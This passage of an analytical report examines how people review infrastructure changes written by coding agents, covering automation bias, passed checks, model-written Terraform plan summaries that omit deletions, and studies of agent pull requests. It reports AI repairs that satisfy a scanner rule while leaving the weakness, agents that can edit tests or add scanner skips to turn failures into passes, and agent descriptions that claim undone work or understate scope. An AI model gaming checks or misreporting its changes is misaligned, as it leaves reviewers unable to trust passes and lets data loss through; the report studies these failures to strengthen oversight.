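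The table treats the two rates as independent, which they probably aren't. Suppose agents improve until only 0.1% of plans contain an unwanted deletion. If approvers still miss 30% of these deletions, the number missed each month falls from 3 to 0.3. If approvers grow less watchful as bad plans become rarer, and miss 60%, it falls only to 0.6. Better agents would still make the company safer, but by less than the drop in their error rate suggests.

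Growing volume has the opposite effect. Reviewing 1,000 plans a month at ten minutes each takes 167 hours, roughly one engineer's entire working time. If the number of plans doubles and nobody hires a second engineer, each plan gets five minutes. If that raises the miss rate from 30% to 40%, eight unwanted deletions would get through each month instead of six.

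## Whether passed checks make reviewers less careful

When a reviewer is short of time, passed checks can make a plan look safe to skip. Psychologists studied automation bias in cockpits and hospitals long before coding agents existed. Their experiments are still relevant because there seem to be none on how passed checks affect people who read infrastructure plans.

### Missing what the aid missed, and following it when it is wrong

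Mosier and colleagues, whose definition *Michael is better than Mehmet* quotes, distinguish two kinds of error. An omission error is missing a problem that the aid also missed, and a commission error is following the aid when one shouldn't. In the encryption example, a reviewer who sees the ticks and never opens the plan makes an omission error. A reviewer who approves the six lines because a scanner required encryption makes a commission error, even though the scanner correctly reported that the storage was unencrypted.

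Skitka and colleagues, quoted in *Black Box Warning*, attribute this to people making less effort when an automatic cue is present. They are less likely to look for other information or to think hard about what they have. According to *Check the box!*, later flight-simulator experiments found that making people responsible for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions reduced the bias, as did teaching them about it and urging them to verify the system. Crews were as prone to the bias as people deciding alone, so a second approver who sees the same passed checks may add less protection than a company expects.

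The experiment that comes closest to testing passed checks used software that warned participants about dangerous prescriptions, so the absence of a warning worked like a pass. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* reports that correct warnings cut prescribing errors by 58.8%, while incorrect output raised them by 86.6%. When the software failed to warn, participants missed 28.7% more errors than people who had no software. Most of the missed errors were serious.

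The effect can be larger still for commission errors, in which people follow wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. A scanner that was wrong about three files in ten would soon lose its users' trust, so these figures probably overstate the effect of an ordinary check. They are more relevant to a model that labels a plan "low risk" and has been right every time so far.

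Recent trials of language models as diagnostic aids have had mixed results. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, models' suggestions helped less experienced doctors but not specialists, and biased output removed much of the gain. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* summarises a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked on written cases. Those with access to a model scored a median of 76% and those without it 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it, so the physicians who had access seem to have relied on it too little.

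### Developers who start from a model's review

*Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) reports the most direct experiment on code. The researchers planted 48 faults in six small programs, each in a Java and a Python version, and analysed 72 reviews by 29 developers. In a third of the reviews, the developer started from scratch. In another third, the developer started from a review by ChatGPT Plus, which then used GPT-4. In the rest, the developer started from a review listing every planted fault, which the researchers had written but presented as automatically generated.

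| | No automatic review | ChatGPT's review | Review listing every planted fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average issues in the final review | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Planted faults found (median) | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Average time | 42 minutes | 56 minutes | 57 minutes |
| Average confidence, out of 5 | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

Developers who started with ChatGPT's review kept an average of 89% of its points. They concentrated on the lines it had named, whereas those who started without it commented on a wider range of lines. The review led developers to report a larger number of minor issues but no more of the planted faults, which two independent developers had rated as the most severe. It saved no time, because developers had to read its comments and check them against the code. The differences in time and confidence were not statistically significant.

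ChatGPT's reviews already contained 42% of the planted faults on average, and the developers ended up with 50%. If they had searched as hard as before and found half of the remaining faults, they would have ended up with about 71%. Tufano and colleagues conclude that the automatic review biased the developers. That may well be right, but the experiment can't distinguish it from another explanation, which is that ChatGPT found the easy faults that the developers would have found anyway.

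With 24 reviews in each condition, the study may also have been too small to detect a real difference, as the paper acknowledges. "Severe" overstates many of the planted faults, since most concerned things like duplicated code or misleading documentation. GPT-4 is also now several generations old. *Automated Code Review In Practice* (Cihan, Haratian and colleagues, 2024), a field study from the same period, reports a similar result for time. At the appliance maker Beko, developers marked 73.8% of a GPT-4 tool's comments as resolved, but the average time to close a pull request rose from five hours 52 minutes to eight hours 20 minutes.

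In the third condition, developers received a complete review, and their own final reviews were complete too. Following the aid did no harm when it was right, so the risk depends on how much the aid misses and whether anyone still looks for other problems.

A later experiment used GPT-4o, which is only slightly newer. In *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review*, Gao, Muñoz Barón and colleagues (2026) asked 34 people, about half of them working developers, to accept or reject nine small Python changes. Participants agreed with the model 67% of the time when it gave only a verdict and 89% when it also gave its reasons. When it added explanations tied to particular lines, agreement was 77%, though the drop from 89% could be chance.

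All nine of the model's verdicts matched the project maintainers' decisions, so agreeing with the model was always correct and the study can't show over-reliance. It does suggest that a bare verdict, the closest thing in the study to a passed check, persuades people less than a verdict with reasons. Only people who saw the line-by-line explanations wrote that they doubted the model's reasoning. One of them overruled the model after noticing that its argument contradicted its verdict. Gao and colleagues also made an error when shuffling the tasks, so some of the differences could come from the code changes themselves.

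### Review habits after automatic checks arrive

Experiments last about an hour, but habits may take months to change. *Test Code Review in the Era of GitHub Actions* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared reviews in six large open-source projects in the year before and the year after each adopted GitHub Actions, a service that runs automatic checks on pull requests. It focused on how people reviewed the tests. This matters because a passed test means little if the test is wrong, and an agent may have written both the change and the test.

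In two projects, Pandas and Spark, comments on test files dropped at once, and in Spark they kept falling. In three others, reviewers had typically commented on almost no test files beforehand. Across all six, reviewers' attention did not shift significantly between tests and the rest of the code (p = 0.537). A shift away from tests appeared only after Sun and colleagues excluded Visual Studio Code as an outlier (p = 0.007). They call this "a sharp pivot toward production code", which is too strong for a result that depends on excluding one of the six projects.

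They also read 770 comments on tests, half from before the change and half from after. About 42 pointed out a defect, and two thirds of those came from before the change. That is a small sample, and the overall mix of topics did not differ significantly between the two periods.

Projects of this size had generally already run automatic tests through other services, so the study mostly compares new checks with old ones. Reviewers could also be commenting less without being less careful, because a check may now report what they used to write themselves. This fits an earlier analysis of 685 projects, summarised in *State-Of-The-Practice in Quality Assurance in Java-Based Open Source Software Development* (2023), which found that automatic building and testing reduced review comments by about one per pull request.

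According to the same summary, more people took part in reviews when builds passed. *Impact of Continuous Integration on Code Reviews* (2018) examined this question by correlating build results with comments. Reviewers may wait for the checks to pass before they start, which would be a sensible use of checks and would count against the idea that a pass generally ends the review. None of this work measured whether people found fewer serious faults after checks passed.

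### What a pass means for a Terraform change

The encryption change could collect four ticks before anyone opened the plan:

| Check that passes | What the pass establishes |
|---|---|
| `terraform validate` | the files are well formed |
| encryption scanner | the database described in the files has encrypted storage |
| `terraform plan` finishes without an error | Terraform has found a way to make the change |
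| tests in staging | the application works with an encrypted database full of sample orders |

All four passes are correct, but the scanner's is the most misleading. A reviewer who remembers last week's failure could easily take the new pass as evidence that the change made the database safer.

In *TerraProbe*, Alsaid, Nebolisa and Abbas (2026) compared how often AI-written repairs clear a scanner's finding with how often they pass other checks. They gave three models a Terraform file and one finding from Checkov, a widely used scanner, and asked for a minimal repair. Their main results are for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small and now dated model. Of its 96 repairs, 83.3% cleared the finding, but only 39.6% produced a working plan and 10.4% passed a scan against all of Checkov's rules.

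The two low figures make the repairs look worse than they were. The models were told to leave unrelated resources alone, so a file with other problems would fail the full scan even after a perfect repair. Many of the planning failures came from the test environment, which couldn't load everything real projects depended on. In small modules with one planted fault, 85.7% of repairs produced a plan, compared with 20.6% in modules from real projects.

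More worryingly, human judges decided that ten of 14 repairs to real modules had cleared the finding but left the weakness in place, though all 14 had passed every check and got as far as a plan. In a typical case, according to the paper, the model moved an unrestricted permission to a part of the policy that the rule didn't cover. Alsaid and colleagues call such repairs "deceptive fixes", although they found no evidence that a model meant to deceive.

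The rate of ten deceptive repairs in 14 is unreliable. It fell to ten in 45 when the researchers improved the test environment and could judge 31 more repairs to real modules, none of them deceptive. Nine of the ten also involve a single rule, CKV2_AWS_11. The paper describes it as a rule about unrestricted permissions, but Checkov appears to use that identifier for a rule about network logs. The study doesn't establish how often models satisfy a rule without fixing the problem behind it, though it is easy to believe that they can.

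*TerraProbe* also couldn't have detected a deleted database. The researchers ran Terraform's plan step with made-up credentials and no live resources, so Terraform would presumably have listed every resource as new and shown no replacements. The judges counted as correct one repair for CKV_AWS_16, Checkov's rule against unencrypted RDS storage. Turning on encryption is the right repair in a test module with no database behind it, but on the live orders database it makes Terraform replace the database, which loses the orders.

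### How much automatic reviewers catch

Many teams now have an agent review each pull request, in addition to running automatic rule-based checks. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) tested how many real bugs such agents find. They collected 1,000 past pull requests from 98 open-source projects, each containing a bug that people later confirmed. Human reviewers had caught half of these bugs before the merge, and people found the other half afterwards. The agents didn't know that each pull request contained a bug.

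The best agent, running Claude Opus 5, named the bug among its first five comments in 71.9% of cases. Each case cost about $3 and took about ten minutes. Claude Opus 4.6, from five months earlier, named it in 47.7%. At that pace the 71.9% figure will soon be out of date, and it already makes the version of ChatGPT that Tufano used a poor guide to how much an automatic reviewer misses.

The bugs the agents missed matter more here than their average performance. The agents did worse on large changes and on changes that mixed several kinds of file. Their odds of finding a bug were about 2.6 times as high when it was visible in the changed lines as when finding it required knowledge of the rest of the project. On 800 further tasks from two large private repositories, where fewer bugs were visible in the changed lines, performance fell by up to 25.5%. The danger in the encryption example isn't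 visible in the changed lines either.

Across the six strongest models, agents opened the file with the bug in 95.6% of runs but diagnosed the bug in only 56.2%. In one case, Claude Opus 5 assumed the faulty line was correct and checked the rest of the file against it. In another, every model accepted a faulty condition because of a claim in the pull request's description that the code worked. Human reviewers may make the same mistake when a model writes the description.

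Yang and colleagues calculate that people and the best agent together would catch 82.1% of the bugs. This is the average of the two halves of the sample: people had by definition caught all the bugs in the first half, and the agent caught 64.2% of those in the second. The calculation assumes that people would find just as many bugs with the agent's comments in front of them. Automation bias could reduce the ten points that people add to the agent's 71.9%. Tufano and colleagues suggest showing the automatic review only after the person has finished their own, which should protect those ten points but would save no time.

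The benchmark covers source code and doesn't count false alarms. According to the paper, results may differ for projects with a lot of configuration, and agents could review without people only when a change is narrow and a mistake would do little harm. That would exclude most changes to a production database.

### When relying on a check makes sense

`terraform validate` is better than a person at confirming that the brackets in a Terraform file match. Reviewers are right to rely on such checks, because repeating them by hand would take attention they need for questions of intent, such as whether anyone wants the old database deleted.

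The prescribing experiment gives some support to this view. If a correct aid cuts errors by 58.8% and an incorrect one raises them by 86.6%, an aid reduces errors overall as long as it is correct more than about 60% of the time. That assumes all errors matter equally, but losing a database is worse than misspelling a tag. Still, most scanners are correct well over 60% of the time on the checks they are built to perform.

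A check can even make reviewers much more careless and still leave the company safer. Let *k* be the share of unwanted deletions that the check stops, *m*₀ the share that reviewers miss without the check, and *m*₁ the share that they miss of the remaining deletions once they have seen it pass. The check reduces the number that get through when

(1 − *k*) × *m*₁ < *m*₀

The company in the earlier example has ten unwanted deletions a month, and its reviewers miss 30% of them. A deliberately pessimistic assumption is that seeing passed checks doubles the miss rate to 60%.

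| Check | Deletions it stops | Reviewers miss | Deletions that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 of 10 | 30% of 10 | 3 a month |
| rule that blocks deletion of databases | 7 of 10 | 60% of 3 | 1.8 a month |
| encryption scanner | 0 of 10 | 60% of 10 | 6 a month |

The rule against deletions prevents more harm than it causes by making reviewers less careful. The encryption scanner stops no deletions, so any loss of care it causes only does harm. The scanner may be excellent at finding unencrypted storage, but the reviewers have taken its pass as evidence about deletions, which it doesn't check.

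Both checks produce the same green tick on the screen, so a reviewer is justified in relying on a check only if they know what it covers and, more importantly, what it doesn't. The reviewer also needs some reason to think that the check still works. An agent that can edit the tests, or add a line telling the scanner to skip a rule, can turn a failure into a pass without fixing anything. Reviewers should not trust a pass that follows such an edit until someone has read the edit.

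It is much less certain that reviewers use the attention they save to consider the intent of a change. The developers in Tufano's study used it to read the model's comments. A reviewer who has just seen 12 checks pass may feel that the review is nearly done, even though the part that needs a person still remains.

Before approving, a reviewer can ask which check would have failed if the plan deleted the live orders database by mistake. If a rule against deleting databases is switched on, the reviewer can reasonably rely on it for that danger. A reviewer who can't name such a check but approves because the others passed is rubber-stamping, since those passes are no evidence about whether the plan deletes the database.

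## Whether reviewers can rely on a plan summary written by a model

A reviewer who has no rule against deletions to rely on, and no time to read several hundred lines of plan, may instead read a plan summary, a short plain-language account of what the plan will do. A model often writes this summary. A summary that opened with "this plan deletes the orders database" would help the reviewer more than a row of green ticks, but one that left out the deletion would be dangerous.

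### Who offers summaries, and the case for them

Several Terraform platforms now use models to summarize plans. According to Scalr's *Stop Troubleshooting Terraform*, its AI feature can give approvers an overview of the plan and its estimated cost, so they can "decide without reading every line of code". env zero highlights the changes its model selects as most important. Harness shows a summary and a risk score from 1 to 10 alongside a table of resources. Terrateam's *AI Integrations* offers scripts that send a plan to whichever model the team prefers.

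One pull request can also produce many plans. In *AI Summary in your GitHub PR comments*, Osterman (2026) describes reviewers scanning rows of "no changes" to find the one part of the system that matters. His company's product, Atmos Pro, now writes a single summary for the whole pull request.

General code review tools do similar work. GitHub Copilot can summarise a pull request on demand. In June 2026, Pulumi added AI reviews for infrastructure, which appear as comments that include a risk assessment. Pulumi skips pull requests opened by bots by default, so a team whose agents use bot accounts has to change that setting. *When AI writes the code, who reviews it?* (Boonstra, 2026) describes a team at Google that attaches an AI-written guide to every pull request, covering what changes, what could break and how risky it is. Boonstra had seen developers click "Approve" reflexively when requests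 came in a constant stream.

The case for summaries is that a correct short account is better than a full one that nobody reads. Let *o* be the share of unwanted deletions that summaries omit, and *a* the share that approvers miss even when the summary names them. If approvers read only the summary, the share they miss is

*o* + (1 − *o*) × *a*

The company in the earlier example has ten unwanted deletions a month, and its approvers miss three of them. If its summaries omit 5% of these deletions and approvers overlook 10% of the rest, the approvers miss about 1.5 a month, half as many as before. The summaries remain an improvement until they omit about 22% of deletions, so a company needs a rough estimate of *o* before it lets approvers skip the plan.

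### A true summary of the encryption change

Suppose the approver of the encryption change reads this:

> The orders database will have encrypted storage, which resolves the open compliance finding. All 41 AWS resources will carry a `cost_centre` tag so that finance can split the bill. Forty of them change in place and keep all their other settings. Permissions and firewall rules do not change.

Every sentence in the summary is true. After the apply, there will be an encrypted database called `orders` with the tag, but it will be empty because it replaces the existing one. The only sign of the replacement in the summary is that 41 resources get a tag and 40 change in place, and few approvers would stop to ask about the other one.

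### How a summary loses a deletion

A model's summary may omit a deletion because the model never received that part of the plan. Terrateam advises teams to truncate large plans before sending them and gives a default limit of 30,000 characters, although the sample scripts on the same page send the whole file. A human-readable plan of 350 lines would probably fit, but one three times as long might not. Cutting off the end removes any deletions listed there, along with the final line that counts how many resources Terraform will destroy.

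A script that filters the plan can do the same damage less visibly. To save space, someone might send the model only each resource's address and first action:

```bash
jq '.resource_changes[] | {address, action: .change.actions[0]}' plan.json
```

In the encryption plan, the first action for the database is "delete". But if the team had configured Terraform to create replacements before deleting the originals, the first action would be "create", and the model's input would show only a new database.

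Other summaries are based on the files rather than the plan. According to GitHub's *Copilot Chat improvements for pull requests* (2026), the assistant uses data such as comments, file changes, commits and reviews. Unless someone has posted the plan as a comment, none of these show the replacement. A strong model may know that turning on encryption forces a replacement, but it would only be making an informed guess about this plan. A rename without a `moved` block is just as easy to miss, because a summary of the files could accurately describe it as a switch to a clearer name.

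Even a model that receives the full plan has to shorten it. Terrateam's sample scripts for Anthropic and OpenAI models limit the reply to 1,024 tokens, which are words or parts of words. For a plan with 200 changes, that allows about five tokens per change, so the model has to group them. Grouping is usually helpful, and GitHub offers it as a separate feature to help reviewers focus on critical changes. But the database's entry contains the same new tag as the other 40, so the model could include it in "adds a tag to 41 resources".

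Totals and scores can also hide a deletion. The totals line that Osterman describes counts the components that changed, failed, stayed the same or were skipped, so a component that loses its database counts only as changed. The Harness score reflects the combined risk of all the changes, not the highest individual score. Depending on how Harness combines the risks, a plan with one deletion and 40 harmless tag changes might score lower than the deletion would alone.

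A summary can also mislead through its wording. A model can describe a replacement as an update, since the database does end up with a new setting. Or it can repeat the purpose given in the pull request, "enable encryption for compliance", instead of stating the effect. This mistake is easy to make when the purpose is already written in clear English and the plan shows the effect as a `-/+` symbol.

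Finally, a correct summary can go out of date. Suppose the agent's first commit only adds tags, and a model summarises that plan. A scanner then fails the pull request, and the agent adds the encryption line. HashiCorp's platform can start a new plan for each commit. It can also cancel unfinished runs for outdated commits, according to *Speed up app delivery with automated cancellation of plan-only Terraform runs*. Cancelling a run doesn't remove a summary someone has already posted.

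Writing the summary from the saved plan file that Terraform will apply, and discarding both together, is safer than warning approvers whenever the current plan differs from the summarised one. HashiCorp notes that functions such as `timestamp()` give a new value every time Terraform runs, so in some projects the warning would appear on every plan.

### Descriptions that don't match the code

*Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Gong, Pinna and colleagues, 2026) scored 23,247 pull requests from five agents on how well the description matched the change. It found a serious mismatch in 406, or 1.7%. The rate ranged from 0.4% for Devin to 8.7% for GitHub Copilot.

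They then classified 432 partial or serious mismatches by hand. In 45.4%, the description claimed changes that the agent had not made. Another 22.0% understated the scope by leaving out significant changes, and 18.8% contained placeholder or generic text. Understatement is the closest match to a plan summary that omits a deletion. It was the most common problem in refactoring (40.5%), which reorganises code without meaning to change what it does, such as by renaming a Terraform resource.

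The 1.7% figure is a poor estimate of how often descriptions omit a deletion. The score compares the length of the description with the size of the change, and checks whether the description mentions the right kinds of file and task. The fluent summary above would probably pass, because it is a reasonable length for six added lines and describes the right kind of work. In a hand-labelled sample of 600, the score caught only 55% of the mismatches it was designed to find.

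Maintainers accepted 28.3% of the badly mismatched pull requests and 80.0% of the others. This gap is weak evidence that reviewers notice bad descriptions, because most of the mismatched pull requests came from Copilot, whose descriptions often listed work it hadn't done, and an empty change is easy to reject. Cursor's most common problem was understatement, and maintainers accepted 67.7% of its mismatched pull requests and 73.3% of the rest. That difference could easily be chance, and only 31 Cursor pull requests were mismatched, so the result is at most a hint that reviewers are less likely to notice what a description leaves out.

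Two other studies are more favourable to agents. *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) found that agents' descriptions were generally close in meaning to their changes. Pham and Ghaleb (2026), in *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment*, compared descriptions with the commits they covered and found an average similarity score of 0.86 for agents, slightly below the 0.88 for people. But similarity is a weak test of whether reviewers can rely on a summary, because one that covers 40 tag updates and omits one deletion is still very similar to the plan.

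### How often model summaries omit things

Omissions have received more attention in medicine, where models summarise patients' records. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) cites an evaluation of 147 AI-written summaries in which clinicians flagged 46 omissions and five invented statements. In another evaluation, 47% of emergency department summaries by GPT-4 contained an omission and 42% contained invented information.

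Lin and colleagues also built a tool to find omissions and tried it on summaries of 25 hospital stays written by Gemini 2.5 Pro, a model from 2025. Two clinicians checked the tool's top ten suggestions for each summary. On average, 5.6 of the ten were omissions that at least one clinician considered meaningful.

These rates don't carry over to Terraform. A hospital stay in their data has about 580 sentences of notes, and clinicians can disagree about which ones belong in a summary. A plan marks each deletion with a symbol, so a current model that receives the whole plan and is asked to name every deletion should do far better. Plan summaries may still follow the same pattern, in which the model rarely invents anything but does leave things out. An approver who has never found a false statement in a summary has little reason to suspect an omission.

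Published tests of model-written summaries of Terraform plans are hard to find. The closest are experiments by Alsaid and colleagues on AI-written repairs. The researchers converted plans to the machine-readable format and compared them with the plans from before the repair, but they scored the repairs, not descriptions of them.

### What reviewers want up front

Reviewers say they are wary of explanations that come with AI-written code. In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) asked 239 practitioners which two things would be most helpful to have at the start of a pull request review to make it efficient. Some picked more than two because the form didn't enforce the limit.

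| Wanted at the start | Human-written | AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| Clear statement of intent and constraints | 70.3% | 47.7% |
| Minimal reproduction or test evidence | 45.2% | 37.7% |
| Account of what AI generated and what a person edited | 11.7% | 35.6% |
| Statement by someone who can explain and maintain the change | 16.3% | 33.9% |

The survey's options did not include an account of what the change would do to a running system, so the results can't show how much reviewers want plan summaries. They suggest that reviewers wouldn't accept a summary as proof. Only 8.8% said an explanation or description most often convinces them that they have checked an AI-written change enough, while 55.2% said their own reasoning through the critical cases does. One respondent wrote, "I don't trust LLM-generated evidence, only code."

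Reviewers who say they distrust a model's plan summary may still rely on it. In the earlier experiment on AI-assisted code review, participants agreed with a model more often when it gave reasons for its verdict. A fluent plan summary could have the same effect on these reviewers, which would be another case of automation bias.

A plan can't supply the most popular item in the survey, because Terraform has no record of why someone wants a change or what must stay as it is. If the engineer writes "turn on encryption and keep the existing orders", a reviewer with a reliable account of the plan's deletions can immediately see that deleting the orders database contradicts that constraint.

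### A deletion list computed from the plan

A short script can produce that account without a model:

```bash
terraform show -json tfplan | jq -r '
  .resource_changes[]
  | select(any(.change.actions[]; . == "delete"))
  | "\(.address): \(.change.actions | join(", then "))"'
```

For the encryption change, it prints one line:

```text
aws_db_instance.orders: delete, then create
```

This line, placed above the model's summary, would show the approver the fact that the summary omits. The script produces the same result every time, handles plans of any length, and reads the saved file that Terraform will apply. It takes an afternoon to set up and is probably the best first step for most teams.

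Like a rule against deletions, the list can't show whether the database is live, and it misses changes such as turning off backups. Some changes delete data even though Terraform marks them as creations. For example, a new lifecycle rule for a storage bucket appears with a `+`, but it can make AWS delete every file more than a day old.

The script also misses Terraform actions, which call outside systems, because it reads only resource changes. If an action runs a cloud function that empties a table, the list is blank but the data is still lost. The script therefore also needs to print every action in the plan. A list can't help with a local program that Terraform runs during planning, because any harm the program does comes before the list exists.

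An empty list should therefore have a narrow label, such as "no resource deletions in this plan", because the script can't establish that there are "no destructive changes".

### Links and a second model

A platform could also link each sentence of the summary to the plan entries that support it. This would expose invented changes and let the approver check a doubtful sentence quickly. *HalluJudge* (2026) similarly tests whether AI review comments are supported by the code change.

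Links from summary sentences to plan entries don't expose omissions, because an omitted change has no sentence to link from. Checking for plan entries that no sentence mentions seems more promising, but it would still pass the fluent summary, because the sentence about tags covers all 41 entries, including the database's. The tool would have to check that the summary covers every action planned for each resource.

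Using a second model to check the summary has a similar weakness. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested models that compare a medical note with the transcript of the consultation. They built 500 pairs of notes, each with one correct note and one containing a single planted error, and tried eight ways of asking a model to judge them. The model ranked the flawed note below the correct one 79% to 94% of the time when the error was an added or altered fact, but only 50% to 63% of the time when the error was a missing fact. Random guessing would get 50%.

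A real checker sees one note and has no correct version beside it. Fox and colleagues measured that too, and detection improved when the model first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note:

| Way of checking a single note | Notes with an omission that it flagged | Correct notes that it flagged |
|---|---|---|
| best of the designs that gave the note a score | 8.3% | 6.5% |
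| list the facts, then check each in a separate call | 24.6% | 2.7% |
| list and check the facts in one call | 36.9% | 6.2% |

Even the best method missed most omissions. The eight original designs ran without reasoning before the answer, to keep costs down, so a current model with time to reason may do better. One of the designs flagged about 20% of the notes with omissions when the researchers switched to a Gemini model. People also miss most errors, but they don't seem to find omissions harder to catch than false statements. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which doctors caught roughly a quarter to a third of planted errors of both kinds.

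An older test on code found the same gap. In *AbsenceBench*, Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) removed about a tenth of the changed lines from pull requests and gave models both versions. The best model scored 40.0% at naming the missing lines, on a measure that penalises both misses and false alarms, while three models that looked for inserted lines all scored at least 86.2%. Newer models have long replaced those tested, but the remedy is still of interest. Marking each place where a line had been removed raised scores by 35.7% on average, because the models then had something to find.

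The hard part of checking a medical note is working out which facts it should contain. For a plan's deletions, a script can list those facts exactly. The second model then only has to check whether the summary states each one, such as that Terraform will delete `aws_db_instance.orders`. That should be much easier than checking whether anything is missing. However, the second model won't check for a lifecycle rule or an action unless someone has added it to the list.

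### A test for omitted deletions

It would not be difficult to measure how often summaries omit a deletion. A researcher could prepare plans with known deletions, have each product summarise them, and check each summary against the computed list. Because that list shows every deletion, people would not need to agree on which facts matter.

The test doesn't need real databases. A prepared state file and the `-refresh=false` option should be enough for most resources. The plans should vary in the ways that could plausibly cause omissions:

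- the number of other changes, from none to several hundred
- where the deletion comes in the plan
- whether it is a plain deletion or a replacement, in either order
- whether the deleted resource has a change in common with the others, such as a new tag
- whether the pull request's description mentions the deletion, leaves it out or denies it

Each plan should also have a twin that is identical except that the resource changes in place. Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026) use a related idea for meeting summaries in *COVERAGE-TRACE*. They alter one fact in the source and measure how much less likely the existing summary becomes, on the theory that the drop should be larger if the summary contains that fact. The method did better than the alternatives they tried, but much of its advantage disappeared when they accounted for changes in wording. With plans, a researcher can simply have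 the model summarize the twin as well. If the two summaries read alike, an approver can't tell from them whether the database survives. The twins would also reveal a model that warns about deletions in every plan.

Scoring needs a strict rule, because a summary can hint at a deletion without stating it:

| Sentence about the orders database | Score |
|---|---|
| "Terraform will delete the orders database and create an empty one." | named |
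| "The orders database will have a new address." | hinted |
| "The orders database will have encrypted storage." | omitted |

Only the first should count as a success. The second is a clue, but a hurried approver would probably not follow it up.

If a product's summaries mention the deletion in all of 300 independently prepared plans, the researcher can be about 95% confident that the product omits fewer than 1% of deletions in plans like those. The researcher should report results for short and long plans separately, because a product that never misses a deletion among ten changes could still often miss one among 400, and approvers are most likely to rely on the summary when a plan is long. A vendor would need to repeat the test after changing the model, the prompt or the limit on input length, because any of these could change which deletions appear in the summary.

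## How pull requests written by agents are reviewed in practice

Prepared plans can be used to test a summary, but they can't show how people handle agents' pull requests in their daily work. GitHub's public records are a better source for that because they show who opened each pull request, who commented on it and whether it merged. They are also relevant to the last part of the earlier test for a meaningful approval, whether reviewers sometimes refuse for good reason.

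### Finding the agents' work

The most relevant study, *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (Barrak, Ksontini and Wehbe, 2026), covers only infrastructure. It analysed 349,156 pull requests opened between January 2025 and May 2026 in 49,241 public repositories. Each pull request mentions a tool such as Terraform and changes at least one of that tool's files. More than four in five involve Terraform.

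Working out who wrote each pull request was the hard part. Barrak and colleagues counted an agent as disclosed if its own account had opened the pull request or the description carried its signature. They then searched every commit in the remaining pull requests for traces such as a "Generated with Claude Code" footer or a line naming an agent as co-author. They call pull requests with only these traces "silent". "Undisclosed" is more neutral, because "silent" suggests concealment and many developers probably never thought to mention the agent. They separated out conventional bots such as Dependabot, which mostly update software versions, and counted all other pull requests as human.

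The human group must therefore include some work that agents did without leaving a trace. This would make agents and people look more alike than they are.

Pull requests with signs of an agent rose from fewer than 100 a month before May 2025 to 8,057 in May 2026, about 23% of that month's total. The monthly total almost tripled, from 12,700 in January 2025 to 35,400 in May 2026.

| Author | Pull requests | Median lines changed | Median files changed | Merged |
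|---|---|---|---|---|
| person (no trace of an agent) | 199,343 | 71 | 4 | 78.9% |
| undisclosed agent | 27,842 | 302 | 8 | 87.4% |
| disclosed agent | 10,779 | 247 | 7 | 76.3% |
| conventional bot | 111,192 | 26 | 1 | 51.8% |

An agent's pull request is typically about four times as long as a person's. The extra length makes faults in the files easier to miss, but it is a poor guide to the length of the plan.

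### Merge rates in the same repository

Undisclosed agents' pull requests have the highest merge rate in the table, mostly because developers use these agents in repositories with high merge rates. People's own pull requests merged 86.2% of the time in repositories that also had undisclosed agents' work, compared with 75.6% elsewhere. When Barrak and colleagues compared pull requests within the same repository and adjusted for size, tool and month, undisclosed agents' pull requests were 4.0 percentage points less likely to merge than people's, and disclosed agents' were 10.4 points less likely.

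GitHub Copilot's pull requests merged 86.6% of the time when a developer pushed the commits and 70.3% of the time when the agent opened the pull request itself. Reviewers may look harder at work that openly comes from an agent, or developers who submit an agent's commits under their own names may have already read them and thrown out the worst. Claude's pull requests merged at nearly the same rate either way (88.3% when a developer pushed the commits and 89.8% when the agent opened the pull request), so an agent's name on a pull request doesn't always make it less likely to merge.

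These rates don't distinguish a colleague's approval from a developer merging their own agent's work. Merging a change is also a separate step from applying it, so the rates don't show whether an approver later refused the plan or approved it without opening it.

### Changes that may destroy data or widen permissions

Two language models labelled about 231,000 of the pull requests by type, and people checked samples of the labels. The models also flagged changes that gave wider permissions or might destroy a resource that stores data. The rates for agents' pull requests varied a great deal with the type of work:

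| What the agent's pull request does | Widens permissions | May destroy stored data |
|---|---|---|
| removes resources | 1.7% | 27.9% |
| migrates to another platform or tool | 12.3% | 25.3% |
| reorganises the files | 2.0% | 15.2% |
| changes existing settings | 10.4% | 7.5% |
| adds resources to an existing module | 24.1% | 5.6% |
| creates new infrastructure | 10.5% | 2.5% |

The figures for destroyed data are tentative. The 240 pull requests that Barrak and colleagues used to validate the labels included only three destructive changes, far too few to show how reliably the model finds them. The models also read only the title, description and changed lines, not the plan, so they could easily miss a replacement like the one in the encryption change.

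With that caution, the study found no sign that agents propose destructive changes more often than people. The model flagged 8.5% of pull requests by people as destructive, compared with 4.5% of those by undisclosed agents and 1.6% of those by disclosed agents. The rate for disclosed agents may be lower partly because they more often create new infrastructure (34.0% of their pull requests, against 21.4% of people's), and a new database has no data to lose. Undisclosed agents widened permissions more often than people (14.2% against 9.8%), but the difference could be due to chance.

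Teams did not obviously reject riskier changes more often. Removals by people merged 91.8% of the time, the highest rate for any type of change. That may be reasonable, since someone has usually decided to retire a resource before anyone writes the pull request.

Barrak and colleagues suggest that changes to existing settings are promising work to delegate to agents, because agents' changes of this kind are merged about as often as people's and carry few risk flags. They chose their criteria after seeing the results and describe them as exploratory. The encryption change also falls into this category, and an average over thousands of routine changes does little to help a reviewer spot one that deletes a database.

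### What a merge rate leaves open

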